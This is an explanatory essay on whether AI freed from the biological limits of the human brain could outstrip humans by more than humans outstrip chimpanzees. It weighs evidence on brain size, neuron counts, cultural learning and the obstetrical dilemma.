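# Biological limits on the human brain, and what AI gains by escaping them

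## What is the argument from lifted biological limits?

Chimpanzees and bonobos are the closest living relatives of humans. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, estimate that the human and chimpanzee lineages split 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago, while *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes* gives about 7 million. The human brain is roughly three times the size of the chimpanzee brain. Humans have developed farming, writing and science and have landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees have done none of these things. The chimpanzee-human gap is this difference in knowledge, technology and power between two species whose biological differences are modest.

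Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that AI could pull further ahead of humans than humans have pulled ahead of their nearest relatives. Human brains evolved under biological limits: the head had to fit through the birth canal, the body had to feed the brain, nerve cells are slow, and children take many years to grow up. Humans pulled ahead despite these limits, and computers do not share them. The argument rests on claims from anthropology, neuroscience and computer science, and it could fail at any of several points.

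### Chimpanzee and human brains

Soft tissue rarely fossilises, so researchers who study brain evolution usually work with the volume of the braincase. In *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023) give an average of 405 millilitres for chimpanzees and 1,330 for living humans, a ratio of about 3.3. Individuals vary a good deal around these averages. Chimpanzees alone range from 307 to 461 millilitres, according to *The Taung child and the biogeographic and palaeoclimatic drivers*.

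Most accounts, including Wnuk's *Brain Evolution* (2015), round the ratio to three. *From fossils to mind* gives a higher figure of "3-4 times". The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives three and a half in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that appears online as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives "around four times" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The figures may differ partly because they compare different brains. Humans of the Pleistocene, the ice-age epoch, had larger brains than people now, averaging 1,499 millilitres in the figures of Tattersall and colleagues, or 3.7 times the chimpanzee average. The earliest members of the human lineage had brains somewhat smaller than a modern chimpanzee's, so brain size has grown about fourfold since then. Three is the better figure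 for comparing living humans and chimpanzees, though the argument depends little on which figure is used.

The human brain also has about three times as many neurons as the chimpanzee brain, with about 86 billion against an estimated 28 billion, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*. The difference is smaller in the cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, language and planning. *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives a count of about 16 billion neurons for the human cortex, and *The elephant brain in numbers* gives an estimate of 8 billion for the chimpanzee's. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* likewise reports that humans have roughly twice as many cortical neurons as other great apes. These counts are uncertain, because the chimpanzee figures are estimates and earlier studies of the human cortex arrived at averages from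 about 10 to 21 billion.

Humans and chimpanzees differ in ability by much more than a factor of two or three. Wnuk notes that only humans produce cities, sonnets and Mars rovers. The difference is less stark between individuals, however. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, an essay critical of the whole comparison, points out that chimpanzees have better working memory (the ability to hold a few items in mind for a short time) than humans and can apparently beat them at some video games, including some with complex mazes. The gap is widest between societies. Humanity harvests hundreds of quintillions of joules of energy a year, while chimpanzees get only the energy they digest from food.

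### Four biological limits

The argument usually involves four limits on the human brain. A baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, and Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports that anthropologists have speculated that the birth canal of a species that walks upright prevents a larger brain. The brain also uses about 20 percent of the body's energy while making up about 2 percent of the body, according to Scientific American's *What Makes the Human Brain Special*. Neurons are slow, sending at most about 200 signals a second by Bostrom's figure. Finally, Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) notes that a human takes two or even three decades to become productive, depending on the kind of work.

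Head size and energy limit how large a brain can be, neuron speed limits how fast a brain of any size can think, and a long childhood limits how quickly a society can add skilled minds. Only the first two could explain why brains stopped growing at about 1.3 litres. The other two matter to the argument because a machine without them would have an advantage even at the same "size" as a human brain.

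### The premises and the conclusion

In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. A modest change in brains went with a vast change in power.
2. Biological limits, and not a lack of further benefit, ended the growth of the human brain.
3. AI is free of those limits.
4. More scale keeps paying beyond the human level.

Conclusion: the chimpanzee-human gap understates how far AI could surpass humans.

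The claim about modest brain changes and vast effects describes only a correlation, but the argument depends on the changes having caused the effects. Humans also have language and build on knowledge passed down through generations. If these account for most of human power, building a bigger artificial brain would not by itself repeat the effect.

The claim that biological limits ended brain growth depends on whether those limits were binding, meaning that relaxing them would have changed the outcome. Suppose that at some point a slightly larger brain no longer helped its owner survive or raise children. The human pelvis would still be narrow, but a wider one would not have led to larger brains. The case for AI would stand even then, because, as Yudkowsky stresses, thinking better is not the same as having more surviving children.

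AI is free of the specific limits that biology puts on the human brain, such as the need for a baby's head to fit through the birth canal. But computers need electricity, chips and something to learn from, and these needs could limit AI as tightly as biology limits the brain.

Whether greater scale keeps bringing benefits depends on headroom, the gap between the human level of an ability and the best possible level. Some abilities, such as playing noughts and crosses, have no headroom. Two adults who know the game well will draw every time, and a machine with unlimited computing power can do no better against either of them. Nobody knows how much headroom there is in abilities such as scientific research or engineering.

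### Parameters, compute and orders of magnitude

"Scale" has a fairly precise meaning in AI. Most current systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions built from simple connected units. The strength of each connection is an adjustable number called a parameter. People often compare a parameter loosely with a synapse, the junction between two neurons, whose strength also changes as an animal learns. During training, a program shows the network many examples and adjusts the parameters a little at a time to reduce the network's errors.

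All of this takes arithmetic. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is a single step of it, such as multiplying two numbers that have decimal points. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that a developer spends on producing a model. It grows with the number of parameters and with the number of examples, so doubling both roughly quadruples it. (Confusingly, FLOPS with a capital S usually means operations per second, which is a speed. A computer that runs at a trillion FLOPS for an hour performs 3,600 trillion FLOP.)

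Because the quantities vary so widely, researchers compare them in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and two are a factor of a hundred. The human brain is only about half an order of magnitude larger than the chimpanzee brain. Bostrom compares a neuron's 200 signals a second with a microprocessor's two billion cycles a second, a difference of seven orders of magnitude. Much of the argument's appeal comes from the contrast between these two differences. Half an order of magnitude in brain size accompanied the whole of human civilisation, and computers offer differences many times larger. However, a processor cycle and a neural signal may not do comparable amounts of work.

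Sotala collected several estimates of the computing speed a mind requires, and they show how hard it is to convert between brains and machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec's figure from 1998 comes to about 10¹¹ FLOPS, and Bostrom proposed 10¹⁴ in 1997. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom thought a faithful real-time simulation of a whole human brain would most likely require 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵. The lowest and highest of these figures differ by fourteen orders of magnitude. Part of the disagreement is about what to count, since a program could do the work of a mind without copying how the brain does it.

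### Who has made the argument

Writers on AI rarely set out all four premises, and they differ over which of them carries the weight.

*Plenty of Room Above Us*, a 2011 web essay, gives an early version of the argument. It describes human intelligence as "a narrow, accidental, temporary marker", the product of limits such as slow neurons and the size of skull that fits through a primate's birth canal. It compares Einstein with a village idiot, and both with a mouse, to suggest that the range of human intelligence is narrow. It then lists five advantages for machines. They could pass signals faster, and they could carry out long chains of sequential steps, while the brain manages only about a hundred in any rapid computation. They could be as large as a building or a city. Their designers could give them better rules of reasoning, and they could inspect and edit their own workings. The essay's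 expectation that designers would build such rules in from the ground up now looks wrong, because today's leading systems are trained neural networks, and their developers cannot easily read or edit what the networks have learned.

Sotala, a researcher then at the University of Helsinki, covered the same subject more systematically a year later. He sorted the advantages of digital minds into four categories: better hardware, self-improvement, co-operation, and freedom from human handicaps such as biased reasoning. Most of these don't depend on brain size. For example, a digital mind could copy itself for only the cost of the hardware to run the copy, whereas raising an American child to 18 cost over 200,000 dollars at the time. Sotala also cited studies in which brain size correlates with intelligence in rats, in humans and across species, and took them to suggest that more parallel computing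 power could make a mind generally more intelligent. But he warned that extra processors might add little speed on tasks that must be done step by step.

Bostrom argues directly from apes to machines. "Minor changes in brain volume and wiring can have major consequences", he writes, as a comparison of the achievements of humans and other apes shows, and the far greater changes open to machines will "probably" have even more profound consequences. He supports this with ten advantages that machines could have, five in hardware and five in software. One is physical size. Signals in a brain travel at no more than 120 metres a second, so the brain has to be small for any two parts to exchange a message and a reply within a hundredth of a second. An electronic system that communicates at the speed of light could meet the same requirement at the size of a dwarf planet, with eighteen orders of magnitude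 more volume. Bostrom attributes the difference between humans and other apes to wiring as well as size, and he mentions that sperm whales have brains five times as large as those of humans.

Yudkowsky had gone further the year before, arguing that brain size reveals very little because most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees are "almost certainly algorithmic", meaning that they lie in how the brain processes information. He reasons that the size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection, so if scaling up the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early human relative with a brain not much bigger than a chimpanzee's, had been enough to make a human, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner. His own case for headroom is that people think poorly compared with a well-designed machine. Most cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and they write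 computer programs with brains that evolved for making bows and arrows and outwitting other people. On this view, lifting the limits on size matters less than improving the design.

More recently, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the subject in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that machines could approach physical limits that human brains come nowhere near. Such machines could think tens of thousands of times faster than people, go without sleep, copy themselves and trade experiences. They add that a strong advantage on one or two dimensions might be enough to prevail, as when the Spanish conquistadors dominated other peoples without any significant difference in brain size or structure. The example supports that point but weakens the comparison with chimpanzees. If a large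 gap in power can open up between groups with similar brains, the size of the gap is poor evidence of how much their brains differ.

### The weak and the strong reading

This argument is used to support two different conclusions. The weak conclusion is that minds more capable than ours are possible and that AI could reach that level. The strong conclusion is that AI will surpass humans by more than humans surpass chimpanzees.

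The weak reading holds if evolution left some room for improvement somewhere, whether in size, speed or design, and machines can use it. It would hold even if the birth canal turned out never to have limited brains. The strong reading requires much more, including some way to compare the two gaps. Vinding describes a popular picture that seems to provide one, a scale on which rats score 30, chimpanzees 60, the village idiot 90 and Einstein 100, with future AI hundreds of points higher. But nobody has measured intelligence on such a scale, and the picture assumes what the strong reading is supposed to show.

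Vinding rejects the strong reading because he thinks the step from chimpanzees to modern humans can happen only once. Humans acquired symbolic language and a technology that each generation improves, and chimpanzees have neither. He calls these zero-to-one differences. Physicists can already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, for instance, so a better mind could refine the predictions but could not repeat the step from having no physics to having some. *Are Human Brains Universal?*, an online forum post, raises a similar doubt. Its author accepts that AI could be a vastly superior thinker but is not convinced that it could solve problems human civilisation never would, in the way that humans solve problems no chimpanzee society will.

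Yudkowsky had taken this objection seriously in 2013. He suggested that humans might be only 1 percent of the way across the threshold of sharing knowledge, and that minds able to transfer complete skills to one another would be much further along. The first 1 percent might bring most of the benefit, but then it is hard to see why the printing press seems to have brought much larger gains than speech or writing. He found it less plausible that humans have crossed a similar threshold in what they can understand, given how many people have tried and failed to learn linear algebra.

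The timing of the human rise also counts against the strong reading. Vinding argues that early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn science and mathematics as people today, yet had neither because no surrounding culture existed to teach them. In a written discussion with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo says that he once found the argument from human evolution to AI "fairly compelling". He changed his mind after looking at the details and concluding that the rise was partly caused by a sharp cultural shift, which AI training will not reproduce. Yudkowsky answers that AI will have other advantages that humans lacked. Human brains "don't scale and mesh", he says, whereas people could plausibly run more and more of an AI.

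## Did larger brains produce the gap between chimpanzees and humans?

Humans have larger brains than chimpanzees and far more power, but that doesn't show that brain size produced the power. Researchers offer three main explanations for the gap. It may come from the size of human brains, from better organisation regardless of size, or from language, which may have given humans cumulative culture, the knowledge that people pass on and add to across generations. These explanations overlap, but they imply different gains from building a bigger machine.

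### More brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain of unusual size. Her laboratory developed a way to count brain cells by breaking tissue down into a liquid containing loose cell nuclei. Her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) reviews the results for more than 30 species. In rodents, a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as large, because the neurons themselves get bigger. In primates, such a brain is only ten or eleven times as large. A rodent brain that weighed as much as a human one would have about 12 billion neurons, a seventh of the human number. The human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size.

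This helps to explain why animals with even larger brains have not built civilisations. According to *The elephant brain in numbers*, an African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human. But 251 billion of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The rest of the elephant's brain has about 6 billion, fewer than half as many as the human cortex alone. In *The human advantage*, Herculano-Houzel (2016) concludes that humans owe their advantage to having more neurons in the cortex than any other species.

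Her counts show that human and chimpanzee brains differ mainly in their number of neurons, but not that this difference caused the gap. In the 2013 chapter she says only that it "might" account for human abilities. Her own estimates for extinct species cast doubt on the idea that neurons are enough. From skull sizes, she and a colleague estimated that Neanderthals and an earlier species, *Homo heidelbergensis*, had 76 to 90 billion neurons, within the range of people alive today, yet neither species farmed or wrote.

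In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) make the most developed recent case that greater brain capacity produced the gap. By information capacity they mean how much information a brain can store, and pass between systems such as memory and attention, in a given time. They argue that human intelligence came from a general increase in this capacity, rather than from a single new faculty such as grammar or inferring others' thoughts, and that the difference in degree became a difference in kind. For example, an animal that can hold only three items in mind will never notice that a sequence runs ABAB, but with room for a fourth it can learn a whole class of patterns.

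If this is right, apes should partly succeed at supposedly human tasks but fail as the tasks get longer. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite a puzzle-box experiment in which some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one-step and two-step solutions by watching others, but only three- and four-year-old children learned the three-step solution. They also discuss analogies, such as "dog is to doghouse as bird is to birdhouse", which require comparing four things. Apes and children under five often fail at these, but chimpanzees succeed at similar tasks after learning tokens that stand for relations such as "same" and "different". A token might help an animal that is short of capacity, because it represents a relation as a single item, but it should not help an animal that entirely lacks the faculty for such reasoning.

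The theory is hard to test, however, because almost any task that apes fail can be described as needing more capacity. Its biology is also unsettled. Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute the extra capacity to a denser cortex, but Herculano-Houzel finds that the density of neurons in the human cortex is normal for a primate. A larger total number of neurons might support their argument just as well. Cantlon and Piantadosi also count memory for sequences among the human advantages, which is hard to reconcile with Vinding's claim that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans.

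### Better organisation

Yudkowsky argues that the brain's organisation mattered as well as its size, because he thinks humans would have appeared much sooner if an enlarged *Australopithecus* brain had been enough. His argument is weak because it assumes that selection for a larger brain was strong throughout. Brain tissue needs a lot of energy, so in a species that could not find the extra food, brain size would have increased slowly even if size were all that mattered.

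Yudkowsky, however, thinks better organisation could itself have led to larger brains. He compares the brain with household lighting. If your rooms are already as bright as you like, more efficient bulbs will cut your bill. But if you would like more light, they may lead you to use so much more that the bill goes up. Similarly, suppose a mutation let an early human do the same thinking with a smaller brain. If extra thinking had been worth little, evolution would have shrunk the brain. Human brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky infers that better organisation made each additional bit of brain more valuable. This assumes that organisation did improve as brains grew, for which his main evidence is the argument about timing. If it did not improve, the growth shows only that the benefits of larger brains outweighed their drawbacks.

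Differences between people suggest that intelligence depends on much more than brain size. Yudkowsky gives a correlation of around 0.3 between brain size and measured IQ, and notes that childhood nutrition or disease could affect both. The mathematician John von Neumann did far more than twice as much scientific work as an average person of his time, but his brain was not twice as large. However, humans share a basic brain design that chimpanzees may not have, so these comparisons may not apply to the gap between the species.

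Anatomists have looked for a difference in organisation in the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is important for planning and self-control. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* includes figures from the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann that put this region at nearly 30 percent of the neocortex (the main part of the cortex) in humans and 17 percent in chimpanzees. But Mariana Gabi, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted neurons in 2016 and found no relative expansion of the prefrontal region in human evolution, as reported in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*. *A Brain for Speech* calls the issue contentious and takes the recent evidence to mean that the prefrontal cortex grew in step with other higher-order regions.

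This evidence doesn't settle Yudkowsky's claim, which is about how the brain processes information. Brains with similar cell counts and regions could still process information differently, just as computers with identical chips can run very different programs.

### Culture

In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities and networks across generations, not from the individual brain. Under the cultural intelligence hypothesis, the psychological version of this view, humans evolved special skills for learning from other people and use those skills to acquire most of their other abilities.

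Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) ran the best-known test, reported in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but were years away from school. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, judging which of two quantities was larger and choosing a suitable tool. The social tasks covered learning from a demonstration, communicating, and "theory of mind", which here meant following a person's gaze and working out what someone was trying to do. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have scored higher on both kinds of task. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

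| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children matched the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and scored twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong support for the cultural hypothesis and no support for the general intelligence hypothesis.

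These averages, however, combine very different results on individual tasks. About two-thirds of the children's lead over chimpanzees on the social tasks comes from social learning, which was tested in only three trials. In the causality tests, 74 percent of chimpanzees used a stick to reach a reward, compared with 23 percent of children. The children did better on the other three causality tasks, such as inferring from a noise where a reward was hidden. Herrmann and colleagues concede that the distinctive human skill might therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as a special case. Guessing may also have narrowed the differences on the physical tasks, since participants could get the right answer by guessing in 90 percent of those tasks but only a third of the social ones.

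Later researchers gave all or part of the battery to many other species, and their results make its scores harder to interpret. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons and found that they did about as well as apes (*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*). A rhesus macaque's brain weighs 70 to 80 grams and a chimpanzee's about 400. If such a large difference barely affects the scores, then equal scores for children and chimpanzees are poor evidence against a general difference between them. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that even ravens performed much like great apes on a similar set of tests.

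Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) make a harsher criticism in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*. They examined nine studies that compared apes with children, including this one, and object that the two groups differed in much more than species. The apes lived in institutions and were tested in cages, while the children came from families and had spent their lives among people who point at things. The children were also two years old, while the apes were 3 to 21. In an earlier study of pointing, Leavens picked out the only two apes that had grown up in a human cultural environment, an orangutan named Chantek and a chimpanzee named Erika, and found that they did about as well as the children.

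Two apes are a small sample, and understanding a pointing finger is much simpler than learning a craft. Cantlon and Piantadosi note that non-human primates do not reach the level of a human child even when people give them more direct social input than usual. Still, the criticism makes it uncertain how large the children's lead is and whether evolution alone explains it.

History supports the cultural explanation better than the test scores do. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* analyses sequences of signs made by hunter-gatherers in Central Europe. Producing them took roughly as much information capacity as the earliest protocuneiform, a forerunner of writing that appeared in Mesopotamia about 35,000 years later. The people who made these signs seem to have had the brains for something like writing, but they had no farms, cities or science. Humans have gained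 most of their power since then, and their brains have not grown.

Culture may in turn have helped to make brains larger. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* describes two theories of a runaway process in human evolution. In the cultural one, individuals who can learn more useful knowledge have an advantage, so brains grow, and larger brains can then sustain more knowledge. There is some evidence of a similar effect in apes. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. Both groups lived in zoos under similar conditions, and the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. We would expect this if generations of social learning had favoured cleverer individuals, although two species can differ for many other reasons.

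All this suggests that brain growth was necessary for the gap but did not produce it alone. A chimpanzee can't learn algebra from books, but people with modern brains also went tens of thousands of years without algebra. The argument's first premise is right that a modest change in brains accompanied a vast change in power, but it is misleading about causes, because most of that power built up long after the brain had stopped growing.

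### Can the step happen only once?

If culture explains most of the gap, AI may have no comparable step left to take. Vinding makes this point with his zero-to-one differences and extends it to whether people could understand a superior AI. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson's reply to the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson argues that goldfish fail to understand humans because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas humans have whole sciences of mind. Vinding also cites the writer Ramez Naam, who points out that physics already sets limits on what a computer built around a star could do. These are reasonable points about understanding, but they are weaker evidence about power, because a person can know in general terms how a chess program works and still lose to it every time.

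Vinding also uses chess as an example of how wide the range of human ability is. In the Elo system, which rates players by their results, an early beginner has about 300 points, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would have about 3,600. On these estimates, the gap between the beginner and Carlsen is more than three times the gap between Carlsen and a perfect player. He accepts that chess is a limited game. Unlike in science and engineering, good defence in chess can often force a draw, which caps how far ahead even a perfect player can get.

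The cultural explanation also weakens a common argument that uses the chimpanzee comparison as evidence for a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time. Chimpanzees have little skill at learning from others and almost no stored knowledge to learn, and each lack helps to preserve the other. Once human ancestors had some of both, each could increase the other, which is partly why the human rise was fast. A language model trains on an enormous store of human writing from the beginning, so developers can improve its ability to use that store step by step, without a sudden new supply of knowledge. This reasoning would stop applying once AI systems produced a large share of new knowledge themselves.

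Yudkowsky anticipated much of this in 2013 in a series of objections and replies. He first concedes that the Moon landing exaggerates the power of a single human brain, because humans far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better. Whatever credit goes to writing or to a larger population cannot also go to better brains, but these contributions are hard to separate because culture needs brains that can use it. He suggests that if engineers linked chimpanzees' brains so that skills passed directly from one to another, the chimpanzees would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years.

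The next objection is that sharing knowledge is a threshold that humans have already crossed. Yudkowsky suggests that humans may be only 1 percent of the way across, but then raises a counterargument. Even if a thousand individuals who share 1 percent of what they know can outdo a hundred million who share nothing, a thousand who share everything might still lose to a hundred million who share 1 percent. Perfect sharing between AIs would then add much less than the first 1 percent did. He again answers by pointing to the large gains from the printing press.

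A similar objection is that any mind that reaches the human level may be able to think about anything thinkable, as in Greg Egan's science-fiction novel *Schild's Ladder*, even though chimpanzees apparently cannot grasp the number thirty-seven. The idea comes from computer science, where any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it has enough time and memory. Yudkowsky replies that a person who cannot follow linear algebra could, given endless time and paper, work through every step of a simulation of von Neumann's brain by hand. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra but the person still would not, so being able to imitate a better mind in principle does not give someone that mind's understanding.

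His general reply is that every advance is a one-time gain, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet advances have kept coming. He accepts that human ancestors crossed real thresholds, but finds it harder to believe that such a young species is 99 percent of the way across any of them. He is also "extremely skeptical" that all the big thresholds are in the past. He names several that humans have not crossed: expanding onto new hardware, rewriting their own source code and carrying out very long chains of reasoning without error.

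This reply succeeds against Vinding's claim that no large steps remain, which Vinding supports with examples but does not prove. But it does not show that the remaining steps are as large as the one from chimpanzees to humans. Yudkowsky himself says that such claims are hard to confirm or refute from records of past growth. The thresholds on his list also come from features of computers. If AI crosses them, it will be because software can be copied and edited, and we can learn little from the history of apes about how much that helps.

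### What more hardware would bring

If larger brains produced the gap, extra hardware should bring new kinds of ability as well as better performance at old ones, provided that some useful tasks demand more capacity than people have. Such tasks are easy to find in language. Cantlon and Piantadosi give the sentence "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", which is grammatical but hard for most people to follow. A mind with more capacity might handle much deeper nesting in a proof or a design, though people already get some of the same benefit from pencil and paper. It is unclear how much each increase in hardware would add, because we can't tell from the single step from chimpanzees to humans whether the marginal return is rising or falling.

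If better organisation rather than size produced the gap, a larger machine running the same methods would gain less. But hardware and methods can make each other more valuable. Yudkowsky compares this to a company paying a million dollars for an innovation that improves all its processes by 1 percent, which is a terrible investment if the company is worth ten million dollars and a great one if it is worth a billion. The distinction between size and organisation is also less sharp in AI than in biology, because training a neural network is itself a search for better ways of processing information. A developer who spends more on computing may therefore get better organisation as well as greater size.

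If culture was the main cause of the gap, AI has already gained much of the benefit by training on human writing, and a bigger model cannot gain it again. Vinding concludes that improving one machine would achieve far less than the chimpanzee comparison suggests, because human power grew through exchange among many brains. But hardware can also run more copies of a model, and Yudkowsky imagines thousands of copied Einsteins passing complete skills to one another. Extra computing power would then act like a larger, better-connected population, and its value would depend on how much the copies could discover beyond what human culture already contains.

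## Did the birth canal limit human brain size?

The birth canal, which passes through a ring of bone in the mother's pelvis, is the best-known biological limit that may have stopped the human brain from evolving to be larger. But a narrow canal limits adult brain size only if the canal could not have evolved to be wider and the brain could not have grown more after birth to compensate.

### The obstetrical dilemma

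The obstetrical dilemma is the hypothesis that upright walking and large infant heads place conflicting demands on the human pelvis. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn coined the term in 1960, in a popular article about tools and human evolution. Haeusler, Grunstra and colleagues (2021) explain in *The obstetrical dilemma hypothesis* that his reasoning began with the ilium, the broad upper part of the hipbone. Upright walking favoured a shorter ilium, which brought the hip joint closer to the joint where the spine meets the pelvis. This reduced the turning force on the pelvis during walking but also shortened the birth canal from front to back. Relative to body size, the inlet (the opening at the top of the canal) is 61 percent as deep from front to back in women as in female chimpanzees, but 93 percent as wide.

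Human ancestors were walking upright at least four million years ago, and their brains began to grow much larger about two million years ago, according to *Humans as inverted bats* (Grunstra, Zachos and colleagues, 2019). Large heads therefore had to fit through a pelvis already adapted to walking. A bigger newborn is, up to a point, more likely to survive infancy, but it is also more likely to get stuck during birth. Washburn thought that humans had solved this problem by giving birth at "a much earlier stage of development", so that more of the brain grew outside the mother.

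Cordey, Webb and Haeusler (2023), in *Take it to the limit*, put the human newborn's brain at 28 percent of adult size, compared with an average of 43 percent in other primates. For an adult brain of 1,330 millilitres, those percentages give newborn brains of about 370 and 570 millilitres. Human babies are correspondingly helpless and start to walk at about 40 weeks, compared with about 20 weeks for chimpanzees and gorillas.

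A baby can be born at an early stage of development after a long pregnancy, though many later writers took Washburn to mean that human pregnancy is short. Human pregnancies last five to seven weeks longer than those of chimpanzees. Human babies seem immature because their brains still have so much growing to do.

Even with this arrangement, birth is dangerous. In an estimated 3 to 6 percent of births worldwide, the baby cannot move down the canal despite strong contractions. This is called obstructed labour, and the usual cause is a mismatch between the baby's head and the mother's pelvis. Haeusler and colleagues cite estimates that it directly causes 8 to 17 percent of maternal deaths.

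### Humans and other primates

For decades, anthropologists believed that other primates had plenty of room to give birth. The belief owed much to a diagram based on the work of the primatologist Adolph Schultz, which textbooks still reproduce. It shows a human newborn's head almost filling the mother's pelvic inlet, while the heads of newborn great apes have space to spare. Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, argue that Schultz's method was misleading because he applied human measurements to every species.

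One problem was how Schultz measured the pelvic inlet. He measured from the top of the sacrum, the bone at the base of the spine, to the top of the pubic bones at the front. In humans this is often the tightest spot. In other primates the sacrum sits higher, so the baby has to squeeze past a lower part of it. Torres-Tamayo and colleagues made three-dimensional models of 130 adult female pelvises from 29 species. For each species they located the part of the sacrum that closes off the inlet and calculated the largest ellipse that would fit inside the ring of bone. In the non-human species, the inlet was 11 percent smaller on average than Schultz's method implied.

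The other problem with Schultz's figures was that they assumed a baby enters the canal with the top of its head first, so that the full length of the skull lies across the opening. Human babies usually tuck in their chins and lead with the back of the head, and the babies of other primates often come out face first. Using measurements from 40 newborns, Torres-Tamayo and colleagues found that the head took up 23.6 percent less area on average in these positions than in the one Schultz assumed.

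They then divided the area of the newborn's head by the area of the inlet. A ratio above 1 means the head is larger than the bony opening. Humans had the tightest fit of any ape. Gibbons were moderately constrained, and the other great apes had ample room. But several monkeys and galagos (small nocturnal primates also called bushbabies) had tighter fits than humans. The ratio was 1.87 in cotton-top tamarins and 1.92 in squirrel monkeys.

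Small primates generally have tighter fits, partly because their inlets are small even for their body size. Humans are unusual in having a tight fit despite their large bodies. Torres-Tamayo and colleagues attribute this to large newborn heads and an inlet much smaller than expected for an ape of human size, which is roughly what Washburn proposed. They reject only the idea that the dilemma is unique to humans.

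Their ranking of the apes may not be final. In 2024 Nicole Webb and colleagues found a similar fit in chimpanzees and humans when they measured lower in the canal, near the end of the sacrum. Torres-Tamayo and colleagues object that the sacrum can tilt backwards during birth and make more room there, by an amount researchers have not measured in most species.

A squirrel monkey can give birth to a baby whose head is larger than the mother's pelvic inlet because her pelvic ligaments relax during labour and her hipbones temporarily separate, which doubles the inlet's area. In baboons the area increases by 30 percent. The ratio of head size to inlet size is therefore a poor guide to danger. Researchers who monitored 281 Japanese macaques over 27 years recorded no birth-related deaths of mothers or babies, even though macaques have a fairly tight fit. In one captive colony of squirrel monkeys,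 by contrast, 16 percent of infants were stillborn. In *Humans are not unique*, Grunstra (2026) reviews the wider evidence and concludes that birth difficulties are common among placental mammals, including wild ones, and that the human risk is not exceptional.

These animals show that a species with a small ring of bone can still evolve larger newborn heads if it also evolves other ways to get them through. Humans may have less scope to do this. The joint at the front of the human pelvis widens by only about 3 millimetres in late pregnancy, perhaps because a looser pelvis would be unstable for walking. But a human baby's skull bones can shift and change shape during birth much more than those of other primates.

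### The mother's metabolism

A rival hypothesis is that mothers give birth when they do because they cannot supply enough energy for a larger fetus. Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues (2012) began *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality* by arguing that human pregnancy is not cut short. It lasts 37 days longer than expected for a primate of the mother's body mass. Newborn humans also have brains 47 percent larger than those of newborn gorillas, the next largest. If a narrow pelvis forced human mothers to give birth early, we might expect them to invest less in each pregnancy than other apes do, but they invest more.

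Dunsworth and colleagues then looked at the energy demands of pregnancy. People can rarely sustain more than 2 to 2.5 times their basal metabolic rate, which is their energy use at rest. Pregnant women reach about twice this rate by the sixth month and then seem to level off, but the fetus needs more energy every week. By nine months its needs are close to pushing the mother above about 2.1 times her basal rate, and she probably could not sustain even one more month of pregnancy. Birth solves the problem because babies grow more slowly afterwards. If this is right, a roomier pelvis would not have produced newborns with larger brains, since mothers could not have fed them in the womb.

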